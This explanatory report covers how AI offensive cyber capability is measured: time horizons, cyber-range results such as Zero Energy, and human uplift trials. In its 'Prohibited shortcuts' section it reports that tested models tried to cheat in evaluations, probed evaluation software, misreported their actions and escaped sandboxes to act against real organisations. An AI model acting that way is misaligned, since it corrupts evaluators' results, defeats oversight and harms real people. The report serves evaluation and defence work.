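AISI uses the same kind of curve with some changes. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the horizons come from "a penalised-logistic fit to token-censored success rates". The penalty discourages extreme fitted values, which matters when a model almost never fails. Token-censoring means that a success counts only if the model reached it within a given token budget. These changes affect the fitted values of *h* and β, but the calculation that converts a 50% horizon to an 80% horizon is the same.

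In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, the worked example is Claude Sonnet 4.5. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI estimates that this model would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the tasks in the narrow suite. The 16 minutes are the expert's time, and the model may take more or less. The model doesn't suddenly fail at 17 minutes either. With an assumed slope of 1, its success rate would fall as follows:

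| Length of task for an expert | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 80% |
| 32 minutes | 67% |
| 64 minutes | 50% |
| 128 minutes | 33% |
| 256 minutes | 20% |

One headline could therefore give the same model's time horizon as 15 minutes and another as over an hour.

### From eight months to under five

Researchers can estimate how long horizons take to double by plotting the horizons of several models against their release dates. AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. A doubling time of *d* months multiplies the horizon by 2^(12/*d*) over a year, which is about 2.8 times at 8 months and 5.9 times at 4.7 months. A horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes after a year at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one.

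AISI's eight-month trend in the December report starts in early 2023, while the 4.7-month estimate starts in late 2024, when models that reason step by step appeared. Because the two cover different periods, the change from 8 to 4.7 months doesn't mean that progress nearly doubled in speed between November and February. The estimate for the later period stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is removed. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

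Other researchers have found similar rates with different tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used 291 tasks and ten security professionals, and estimated that 50% horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. *extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes an earlier estimate, based on five sets of cyber tasks, of a doubling time of about five months. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024 on METR's software tasks.

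The horizons themselves agree much less well. In June 2025, Peters put the best models' 50% horizon at six minutes, while AISI's figure for the middle of that year was over an hour. One possible reason is that the people whose times were used differed in skill. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a program as the people who maintained it. If everybody in a study takes twice as long, every horizon doubles, but the doubling time stays the same. The rate of growth is therefore more trustworthy than any single horizon, as long as the human times are off by about the same factor for short and long tasks.

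A single S-curve may also be too simple. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data on 228 software tasks, found that the time a task took humans was a good guide overall to how hard it was for models, but with a "notable kink" between 2 and 30 minutes. If cyber tasks have a similar kink, a horizon of 16 minutes would fall in the range where the curve fits worst.

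### Too few long tasks

A time horizon can only be measured with tasks that the model sometimes fails. In May 2026, AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest taking 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time under that cap, and the sixth every time once AISI removed it.

These two models failed so few tasks that the data show their horizons are long but not how long. Curves with horizons of 20 and 200 hours both predict success on nearly all the tasks, so AISI's uncertainty ranges for the two models have very high upper limits. Without the token cap, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate horizons.

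Six tasks are also a small sample of the tasks that would take an expert a working day. A model that can solve only 61% of such tasks would still solve all six about one time in twenty (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). A perfect score on these six is therefore strong evidence that the model can do some day-long tasks, but weak evidence that it can do nearly all of them.

Public benchmarks have reached the same limit. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), the security company Armadin had concluded by the end of 2025 that these benchmarks were "totally saturated". Its co-founder David Slater told Axios that the company's agents, with extra training and human expertise, had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Irregular released a harder test in June 2026, and AISI is building tougher ones. Slater argues that new tests should also measure how much effort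 and money an attack takes.

### Leaked solutions

Players publish write-ups of most competition challenges, and security researchers publish details of flaws once a fix is available. A model may therefore have read the solution to a test during training, a problem called contamination. It can then score well by recalling that solution. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) warns of a subtler version, in which developers train an agent on write-ups and then test it on challenges from overlapping competitions. Even if the agent hasn't seen the exact solution, it may have learned the habits of the people who set the challenges.

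The maintainers of the Cybench leaderboard have lowered some older models' scores because of contamination. But contamination can't explain most of the progress, because scores have risen similarly on private tasks. On Irregular's hardest private tasks, which require finding several flaws and combining them, leading models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late that year. Scores on AISI's expert tasks, which are also private, show a similar rise.

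Keeping tasks private only protects against a model having seen the tasks themselves in training. The experts who write them learned from the same public material as everyone else, so a task may use a familiar trick in a new setting. A model that recognises the trick still shows a useful skill, because real targets contain familiar mistakes too.

### Weak set-ups and low token caps

Unlike contamination, which inflates scores, a poor test set-up makes a model look less capable than it is. Evaluators call the work of getting a model to perform at its best "elicitation". AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model and raised its success rate on a set of development tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The improved scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture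 the Flag Competitions* (2026), which compares several published benchmarks, found that turning a bare model into an agent raised scores more than moving to the next model generation.

An evaluator who builds a single scaffold can't know what a more inventive team would achieve. One remedy is to invite other teams. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes a live competition that opened to outside developers' agents in March 2025. The best agent finished in the top 10% of more than 8,000 registered teams.

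The token cap is now the largest reason that AISI's results underestimate models. When AISI raised the cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens, models solved about 8% of tasks that they had never solved before. Success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. All ten models in the CTF data that McFadyen and colleagues analysed were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even those scores are lower limits. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on Cybench also rises with the money and tokens spent on each task.

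Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit is more likely to cut them off. AISI's rule of thumb is that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person one minute, and millions on a task that takes an hour. A limit of 2.5 million is therefore more than enough for a short puzzle but can be too low for a long one. For one recent model, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the best models in mid-2026, AISI estimated an increase from about 2 hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour figure calls for caution because it comes from extending the fitted curve beyond AISI's longest task, which AISI had described in May as 12 hours long.

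The cap also affects how fast progress appears to be. Newer models make better use of a large token budget than older ones, so a low cap hides more of their ability. For models from the year before AISI's mid-2026 analysis, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A difference of that size would shorten a doubling time of five months to just over three.

A low token cap is still worth keeping alongside a high one. AISI can compare models from different years only if it tests them in the same way, and a low cap leaves enough failures to measure. Results under a low cap also give some indication of what attackers with little money could do. A result at 50 million tokens is closer to what a determined attacker could achieve, and at about $10 a run, that attacker would not need to be rich.

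A more useful figure for an attacker's budget is the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each attempt costs $10 and one in four succeeds, a solution costs $40 on average. This figure is high when the budget per attempt is very small, because almost nothing succeeds, and it rises again when the budget is very large, because the agent keeps spending money on attempts that have already gone wrong.

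### Prohibited shortcuts

An agent can also get a flag without solving the task. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had examined for this behaviour had tried to cheat, without being told to. AISI counts an action as cheating if it pursues the goal by a route the task should not allow and either falls outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. Common examples were searching the internet for a solution, attacking a machine other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

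The five models were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview (CyberScoop). GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its attempts (The Decoder, *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*) and Mythos Preview in 7.8% (ThreatCluster, *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations*, 2026). More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than others. AISI thinks cheating depends more on the details of a model's training than on its ability.

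AISI found these cases by having another language model read each agent's reasoning and actions. AISI treats the rates as lower limits because this monitor may miss some cases. Asking the agents was unreliable because they did not always report what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the shortcut.

Attempted cheating affects a score only if it succeeds and nobody notices. AISI staff read the records of runs by hand before publishing capability results, and they believe that no undetected cheating has inflated those results. If all of GPT-5.4's attempts at cheating had worked, and the model would otherwise have failed each time, its success rate would have been 14 percentage points too high. That error would be large compared with a three-point gap between two models, but small compared with the rise on expert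 tasks from zero to about 70%. Cheating was a more serious problem in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6, which AISI describes as significantly affected.

The sandbox can also fail. OpenAI has disclosed that its models reached the public internet during external cyber tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which agents with open internet access took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A model that gets online can do harm, and during a CTF it may also find the published solution.

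### From solo success to uplift

When an agent solves a task alone, anyone who can start the agent can get the same result. The uplift for somebody who only passes on the agent's work is therefore about the agent's success rate minus the rate that person would reach with a search engine and ordinary tools. A beginner's own rate on AISI's expert tasks should be close to zero, since these tasks typically require ten years of experience. GPT-5.5's 71% success rate would then mean an uplift of about 70 percentage points on those tasks, close to the largest the model could give.

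This calculation assumes that the beginner can set up the agent, describe the task well and recognise when something has gone wrong. These requirements have become easier to meet. RAND's volunteers found the harder CTFs in its study very difficult, even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. Sperisen and colleagues report that people with no cybersecurity expertise can now solve all of these challenges with an agent.

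Solo scores are less useful for judging how much an agent would help an expert, because they don't show whether the agent can solve tasks the expert can't. Suppose an expert can solve 80% of a set of tasks and an agent can solve 71%. If the agent solves only tasks the expert can also solve, it adds nothing to the expert's success rate, though it may save days of work. If their failures are unrelated, the two together could solve 94%.

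The tests also usually measure what a model can do with its safeguards weakened or removed. In the joint test of Kimi K3, for example, CAISI and AISI switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models they used for comparison. An attacker with an ordinary account may get refusals or a ban, so the model can add much less to their skill than it would without safeguards. Attackers who use open-weight models avoid most of these obstacles, and in mid-2026 those models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models.

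Single tasks also leave out some of an attacker's work, because the designers have already chosen the target, made sure it has a weakness and put the agent within reach of it. In AISI's tests, nobody is defending the system, and the agent is not penalized for setting off an alarm. If an attack had five steps, each as hard as AISI's expert tasks, an agent with a 71% chance at each step would complete all five only about 18% of the time, because the chances multiply.

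Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex, a model from February 2026, did well on narrow, clearly defined tasks. Irregular expects it to help moderately skilled attackers in particular. But the model completed none of the longer scenarios in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of extended operations. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

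## Tests of models attacking simulated networks

A capture-the-flag challenge ends when the agent breaks into one system. In a cyber range, the agent usually has to go on from that system to find other machines, decide which are worth attacking, and work towards a goal that may be dozens of steps away, such as control of the whole network.

Attacking a simulated network takes planning and a good record of what the agent has learned, because a password from the first machine may open the ninth. Mistakes also have longer consequences than in a single task. The agent may crash a service or lock an account that it needs hours later, and it then has to notice the problem and work around it.

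### The arithmetic of a long chain

Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the agent has a 95% chance of success at each one, and a single failure ends the attack. If the steps are independent, the agent completes the whole attack 0.95³² ≈ 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the attack about 72% of the time, and at 90%, only 3%. Because a fairly small gain in reliability can raise the completion rate so much, results on cyber ranges can jump from one model to the next even if the underlying skill has grown steadily.

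Real runs differ from this calculation because one failure rarely ends an attack. If nobody is watching the network, the agent can try again. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each try would finish fewer than one run in a thousand if it had one try per step, but 77% of runs if it had three independent tries per step. Many networks also offer several routes to the same goal, so an agent that can't get into one machine may be able to reach the goal another way.

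Retries help much less when the failures have a common cause. An agent that lacks the skill for a particular step will probably fail at it however often it tries, so most of its runs will stop there. In that case the difficulty of the hardest step matters more than the number of steps.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI has published the longest series of range results. Its first corporate range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The network is small and weakly defended, the designers planted a route through it, and the agent starts with access to it. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system and the office computers connected to it.

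| Published | Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
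| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

In the April tests, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps on The Last Ones. It reached the end in three of its ten attempts, so the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. The unfinished Mythos attempts therefore got only slightly further than a typical Opus attempt, and the clearest difference between the models was that Mythos sometimes finished. Partial attacks can still be harmful, since an attacker who wants particular files may not need control of the whole network.

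The newer version of Mythos Preview was a later checkpoint, or saved state, of the same model. In the simple calculation above, a rise from 3 to 6 completed attacks in ten would require reliability per step to rise from 96.3% to 98.4%. Ten attempts is a small sample, though. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, the newer one would still complete at least three more attacks than the first about one time in eight. The results on Cooling Tower make luck a less likely explanation, because the first version never completed that range and the newer one completed it three times.

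The first version had failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the result gave little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI also noted that notable jumps in capability can happen without a new model release. A test of one checkpoint can therefore be out of date a month later, even if the model's name hasn't changed.

### More tokens, more steps

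AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, forty times the cap it uses to estimate time horizons, and plotted the average number of steps completed against the tokens spent. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the curves for older models such as GPT-4o flatten early, while those for the newest models climb steeply after the first million tokens. Mythos Preview's average was still rising at 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have got further with a larger budget.

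The shape of the curve helps explain why a model fails. A flat curve suggests that the model has reached a step it can't do and that more attempts won't help. If the curve is still rising, the model was still making progress when it ran out of budget. The right-hand ends of some curves are less certain, because AISI ran several models fewer times at the high budget. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million.

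### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published the first results from a much harder range in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way to take it over. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on computer security, reviewed the design.

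Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the builders of Zero Energy hardened the network against attack using many standard defensive practices, including threat modelling (working out beforehand how an attacker might proceed) and an expert review of the security design. Unlike The Last Ones, where the designers built in a solution, Zero Energy came with no guarantee that one existed. Every successful run used a route that the builders hadn't intended.

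AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and the model took over the network in all 12 runs without human help. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 11 of 12 runs, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut the other one short. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, although AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. GPT-6.2 Astra might still fail sometimes, but a model with a true success rate below 78% would succeed in all 12 runs less than one time in twenty.

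GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both cost roughly $10 an hour, so the newer model was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. The fastest of its twelve runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. An attacker might be able to get a similar time by starting twelve copies together and stopping them all when the first one succeeded, which would cost a little over $600 at $10 an hour.

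Some coverage compared the five-hour run with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9 points out that this compares passing a test with building one, and doesn't show how long human attackers would take. The five months do show how quickly evaluators' tests are becoming obsolete. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

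Besides applying known techniques, the two models got in by forming hypotheses about the network, testing them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI calls this "original and experimental security research" and had not seen it in its ranges before. This behaviour makes it unlikely that the results came from memorised solutions, especially since AISI had never used the range before and had switched off internet access.

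### How hard is a hardened target?

Under OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and AISI says its results support the rating, particularly on the second criterion.

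The testing company Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws across a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. It concluded that the model could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems".

The two findings can both be right, because networks can be hardened to different degrees. Zero Energy followed good practice, which many real companies don't, but one team built it in five months and nobody was guarding it. Irregular's hardest targets were evidently stronger in some respect. In its wording of the threshold, OpenAI doesn't specify how strong a target must be to count as hardened, so evaluators could agree on every result and still disagree about whether a model had crossed it.

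### What the simulation left out

A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to Zero Energy's internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but Thesis9 reports that AISI treats their starting position as "assumed compromise", meaning that the attacker is assumed to have a foothold already. The results are therefore strong evidence that the models can take over a network from inside, but much weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. If an attacker had a one-in-five chance of getting in, only one attack in five would succeed even if the model never failed after that.

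The mistake makes little difference for some attackers, because criminals can start with stolen or purchased passwords, which would give them more than the models had. In the next version of the range, AISI plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start with an existing foothold.

Zero Energy also had no security team to investigate suspicious activity or remove the intruder, though automated controls could block some actions. So the results don't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network.

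The effect of the network's size is less clear. Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users. A larger network would take longer to explore, but it would also have more unpatched machines and more people who might type a password into a fake page. The lack of internet access probably made the test harder, since a real attacker could look things up and download tools.

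AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get from them. It calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because passing one range doesn't show the upper limit of a model's ability.

### The official response

The NCSC responded on the same day with a statement titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the agency warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into "any hardened organisation today". The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, particularly those that don't meet the government's security standards. It also thought such attacks would probably be detectable.

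That estimate goes beyond what AISI tested, but it is plausible because many real networks are weaker than Zero Energy. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems, mostly by simple methods such as logging in with exposed passwords (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). These incidents don't give a success rate, but they show that breaking into some real systems takes no original research.

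The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027. It advised organisations to take systems off the internet where possible, install security updates on the rest within hours rather than days, and treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large international group of experts and published in February, judged that models could not reliably run long attacks without human help. This matched the evidence at the time, since no publicly released model had completed The Last Ones. By December, two models had completed a harder range without human help in 23 out of 23 finished runs.

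The February judgement is therefore out of date for undefended simulated networks. This change matters a great deal for uplift. A novice with a search engine and ordinary tools would have almost no chance of taking over a network like Zero Energy, but anyone able to run GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards could probably do so for a few hundred dollars if they already had a foothold in the network. AISI's ranges were not built to test whether the judgement still holds for live networks with a security team.

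### AgentCyberRange

AISI keeps its ranges private, so other researchers can't repeat its tests. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a public alternative built at Fudan University in China. The range tests two stages of an attack separately. In the web stage, the agent looks for 110 flaws in 15 real web applications, a type of software that often gives attackers their first way into a company. In the post-exploitation stage, the agent starts from a single entry point and tries to spread through one of eight simulated company networks, which together contain 156 internal machines.

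The best of the six systems tested was GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold. It solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the post-exploitation tasks. The researchers also gave the agents hints, such as which pages of an application were vulnerable or how the network was laid out. With more concrete hints, GPT-5.5's scores rose to 33.0% and 46.3%. Finding where to look was evidently a large part of the difficulty, but GPT-5.5 still failed more than half of the tasks when given the hints.

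These percentages look low beside AISI's results, partly because of what they count. A score of 16.1% on the web stage corresponds to about 18 of the 110 flaws, or slightly more than one per application. A defender would want to find all of them, but an attacking model that misses most of an application's flaws may still be able to break in using one that is serious enough to give a foothold.

The 31.7% figure is close to GPT-5.5's 3 completed attacks in 10 on The Last Ones only by coincidence, because it counts individual tasks rather than whole attacks. Liu and colleagues also limited the number of steps each agent could take, while AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens. The models Liu and colleagues tested came before the GPT-6 generation, and GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy shows how poorly one generation's results can predict the next generation's.

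Liu and colleagues found that the agents often missed hidden parts of an application, got different results when they repeated a task, and failed at chains of several steps. They also found real flaws unknown to the researchers, including one in a popular AI image-generation program. The benchmark's tasks cover only flaws the researchers had listed, so it undercounts the agents' ability to find new ones.

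### What a defender would change

On a guarded network, every action risks discovery, so the retries that help an agent finish a long chain of steps also make it more likely to be caught. Suppose each action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of setting off an alarm that gets the attacker thrown out. An agent that needs 200 actions would go unnoticed 82% of the time, but one that needs 2,000 would go unnoticed only 14% of the time. Running twelve copies at once to find the fastest route would multiply the number of actions further.

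Models also seem to have improved less at hiding than at breaking in. Irregular, which scores several skills separately, gave GPT-5.6 Sol an average of 94% on simulated network attacks and GPT-6 Astra 100%. The score for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%, but the score for evasion, or getting past detection, was almost unchanged, at 51% and 52%. The same two models had very different results on Zero Energy, so results on a range without defenders can improve dramatically while evasion, which matters on a guarded network, barely changes.

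Some public tests have included defences. A few of the ranges in AgentCyberRange have security software on their machines and also contain honeypots, which are decoys that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them. The agents sometimes altered their attack code to get past the security software, but they also triggered honeypots and left signs that could warn defenders.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test, in which an attacking agent faced the same networks with and without AI agents defending them. The defenders could fix weaknesses, watch for intruders and respond during the attack. Without defenders, the attacker's success ranged from 41% to 100%, depending on the network, compared with 0% to 55% when they were present. On two networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30, the best defensive arrangement cut the share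 of flags the attacker captured from 100% to zero.

Results on two professional training ranges were more mixed. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker took all 16 machines when unopposed and none against a defender. In a company scenario, the defender reduced the number of captured machines by 45% and slowed the attacker to a third of its former speed. A smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times faster in the company scenario, but still lost 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender. It had failed to change the stolen passwords and had locked itself out of the network. An attack can therefore be easy to detect and still succeed, so organisations can take only limited comfort from the NCSC's view that AI attacks would probably be noticed.

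These results may overstate how well a real company would do. The attacker had only 60 minutes on the networks of 6 and 30 machines, while GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours on Zero Energy. Some of the benefit came from repairing weak machines rather than catching an intruder, and a company could do those repairs without an AI defender. The attacking agent also dates from spring 2026, before the GPT-6 models. Most of the researchers work for two security companies, one of which supplied the professional ranges. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that attackers and defenders will improve together because they can use the same models, but their experiments compare models from a single period, so they can't confirm this.

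A defending agent on a test network also has more freedom than one in a company, because it can change every password or disconnect a machine without stopping anybody's work. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September 2026 that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, as Martin reports. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a study of an automated defender for office and industrial networks, partly addresses this problem by counting the disruption the defence itself causes. Its system uses fixed rules to respond quickly to obvious threats and a language model to connect weaker signs across several machines. On live test networks, the language model contained attacks that the fixed rules could not.

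None of these studies tests a model as strong as GPT-6.2 Astra against an experienced human security team. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, but Zero Energy has only automated controls. For the strongest models, there is therefore much better public evidence about taking over a network than about staying there unnoticed.

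## Controlled studies of people with and without a model

A controlled study measures uplift more directly than testing a model alone on an exam, a puzzle or a cyber range, because it includes the person using the model. Someone who misuses a chatbot picks the target, describes the problem, decides whether to believe the answer and has to notice when an attempt has gone wrong. But controlled studies are slow and expensive, and the models in them are usually out of date by the time the results appear.

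### Random groups and crossovers

Nobody can attempt the same task afresh twice, so most trials randomly assign people to work with or without a model. If the trial is large enough, the two groups will have about the same mix of skill, patience and free time, and the difference between their average results is an estimate of the average uplift. If people chose their own group, the keenest programmers might all choose the model and do better for reasons unrelated to it.

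Some researchers instead use a crossover design, in which every volunteer does two different tasks, one with the model and one without. This removes differences between people from the comparison, so the study needs fewer volunteers, but the two tasks have to be equally hard and the order has to vary between volunteers.

### What the designer has to choose

Researchers cannot recruit real attackers for a trial. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an updated report on interviews with people who run uplift trials, describes how researchers rely on students, professionals and other stand-ins, whose motives differ from an attacker's. A criminal who expects a ransom has a reason to continue after a frustrating hour, when a volunteer may give up. Skilled volunteers are also expensive, which keeps trials small. The 16 trials that the interviewees discussed ranged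 from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of people, and designers also have to make sure the comparison group keeps to it. This is harder than in a drug trial, where patients in the comparison group usually can't get the drug, because anyone with a browser can open a chatbot. If the true uplift is 18 percentage points, and a fifth of the comparison group secretly uses a model and benefits as much as the group given one, the measured difference falls to 14.4 points. Interviewees suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking websites, and offering an "amnesty" after the trial so that people who had broken the rules could admit it and researchers could exclude their data.

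Tasks have to be narrow enough to score, which limits what a trial can rule out. One interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route to an attack reveals little about untested routes. The two groups will also have similar results if nearly everybody fails or nearly everybody completes a task, even if the model helps a good deal with parts of the work.

The designer must also decide how long participants get and whether to teach them to use the model first. An interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift for a complete novice who had never used a model, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. A short trial without training therefore measures how much a model helps someone who has just started using it. A longer trial is closer to real use, but the model may change during it. One interviewee was planning a cybersecurity trial when an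 update made the model refuse more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version.

Finally, the designer chooses an outcome to measure. Completing the whole attack is closest to what matters, but measuring only that discards information, because a person who completes nine of ten stages counts the same as one who never starts. Counting completed stages uses more of the data, but the average doesn't show whether anyone finished. Four people who each complete a quarter of an attack have the same average as a group in which one person finishes and three do nothing, though only the second group has broken into anything.

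Whatever the design, participants know whether they have a model. Someone who expects it to help may try harder, and someone in the comparison group may feel disadvantaged and give up early. Researchers can still hide each participant's group from the people who grade the work.

### Meta's volunteer study

In 2024, Wan and colleagues recruited 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half "novices" with technical backgrounds in other fields. The novices knew little about hacking, but they worked at a technology company and so were not typical of the public. Each person spent an hour on a hacking challenge with ordinary search engines but no language model, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty, in which they were encouraged to use Llama 3 405B through a chat window.

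Both challenges came from Hack The Box, a commercial training site. Wan and colleagues recorded how many phases of the attack each person completed and how long each phase took. The phases ranged from scouting the network and identifying a weakness to exploiting it and gaining higher privileges.

With the model, novices completed 22% more phases and saved an average of 9 minutes 12 seconds per phase. Experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved an average of 1 minute 44 seconds per phase. Neither change in the number of phases completed was statistically significant. The 22% gain is also modest, since a novice who completed two phases unaided would complete about two and a half with the model. No novice completed a whole challenge in either hour.

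Experts were less impressed than novices, and one expert wrote, "It's good to know that the AI is as bad as I am". Novices reported less mental effort and felt they were learning faster.

The order of the two hours makes these figures hard to interpret. Everyone worked without the model first, so any difference between the hours mixes the effect of the model with the effect of going second:

second hour − first hour = effect of the model + effect of going second

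The effect of going second includes practice, tiredness and any difference in difficulty between the challenges. Because every volunteer used the model second, this effect can't be separated from the effect of the model. If half the volunteers had used the model first, their results with the model minus their results without it would have equaled the effect of the model minus the effect of going second, rather than the sum of the two. Averaging the two halves would then have cancelled the effect of going second. For example, if the model adds 0.2 phases and going second adds 0.3, volunteers who use the model second will appear to gain 0.5 phases from it, and those who use it first will appear to lose 0.1. The average is 0.2, which is the model's actual effect.

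Wan and colleagues acknowledge that people may have reused methods they learned in the first hour, which would make the model look better than it was. Other problems would have made it look worse. Some sessions ran over into people's meetings, and some volunteers let the model finish long answers so that the observers would have the complete text. One answer that the researchers reproduce took 37 seconds to generate, and twenty like it would have used up 12 minutes of the hour. The true uplift could therefore have been higher or lower than 22%.

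The study provides evidence that a 2024 chatbot did not turn technical employees into successful hackers within an hour, but much weaker evidence about whether the chatbot helped them a little.

### RAND's randomised trial

Aguirre and colleagues avoided order effects by using separate groups. AISI commissioned their trial to find out how much AI helps attackers below expert level. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted hacking challenges, and the researchers gave only half of them AI tools. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

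The trial had two skill tiers, novices and "technical participants". The second tier included people with some background in cybersecurity, but its skill level was well below that of Meta's group of offensive specialists. People worked on tasks in network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The researchers divided each of three complete attack chains into a series of questions, so they could see how far people got as well as whether they finished.

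On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The uplift estimates for chain completion were generally not statistically significant for either novices or technical participants.

Among people who finished a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it. A novice who would take six hours without AI would take about 2 hours 45 minutes with it. The speed gain for novices was not statistically significant either, and it was measured only among the minority who finished.

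#### Getting started

AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues think this "onboarding" uplift came from some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to continue.

Helping novices get started can raise the completion rate a lot without making anybody better at the later stages. If half of a group of novices get past the first question and 60% of those go on to finish, 30% finish overall. If a model gets 80% of them past the first question but doesn't help after that, 48% finish. The 18-point gain comes entirely from people who would otherwise have been stuck at the beginning.

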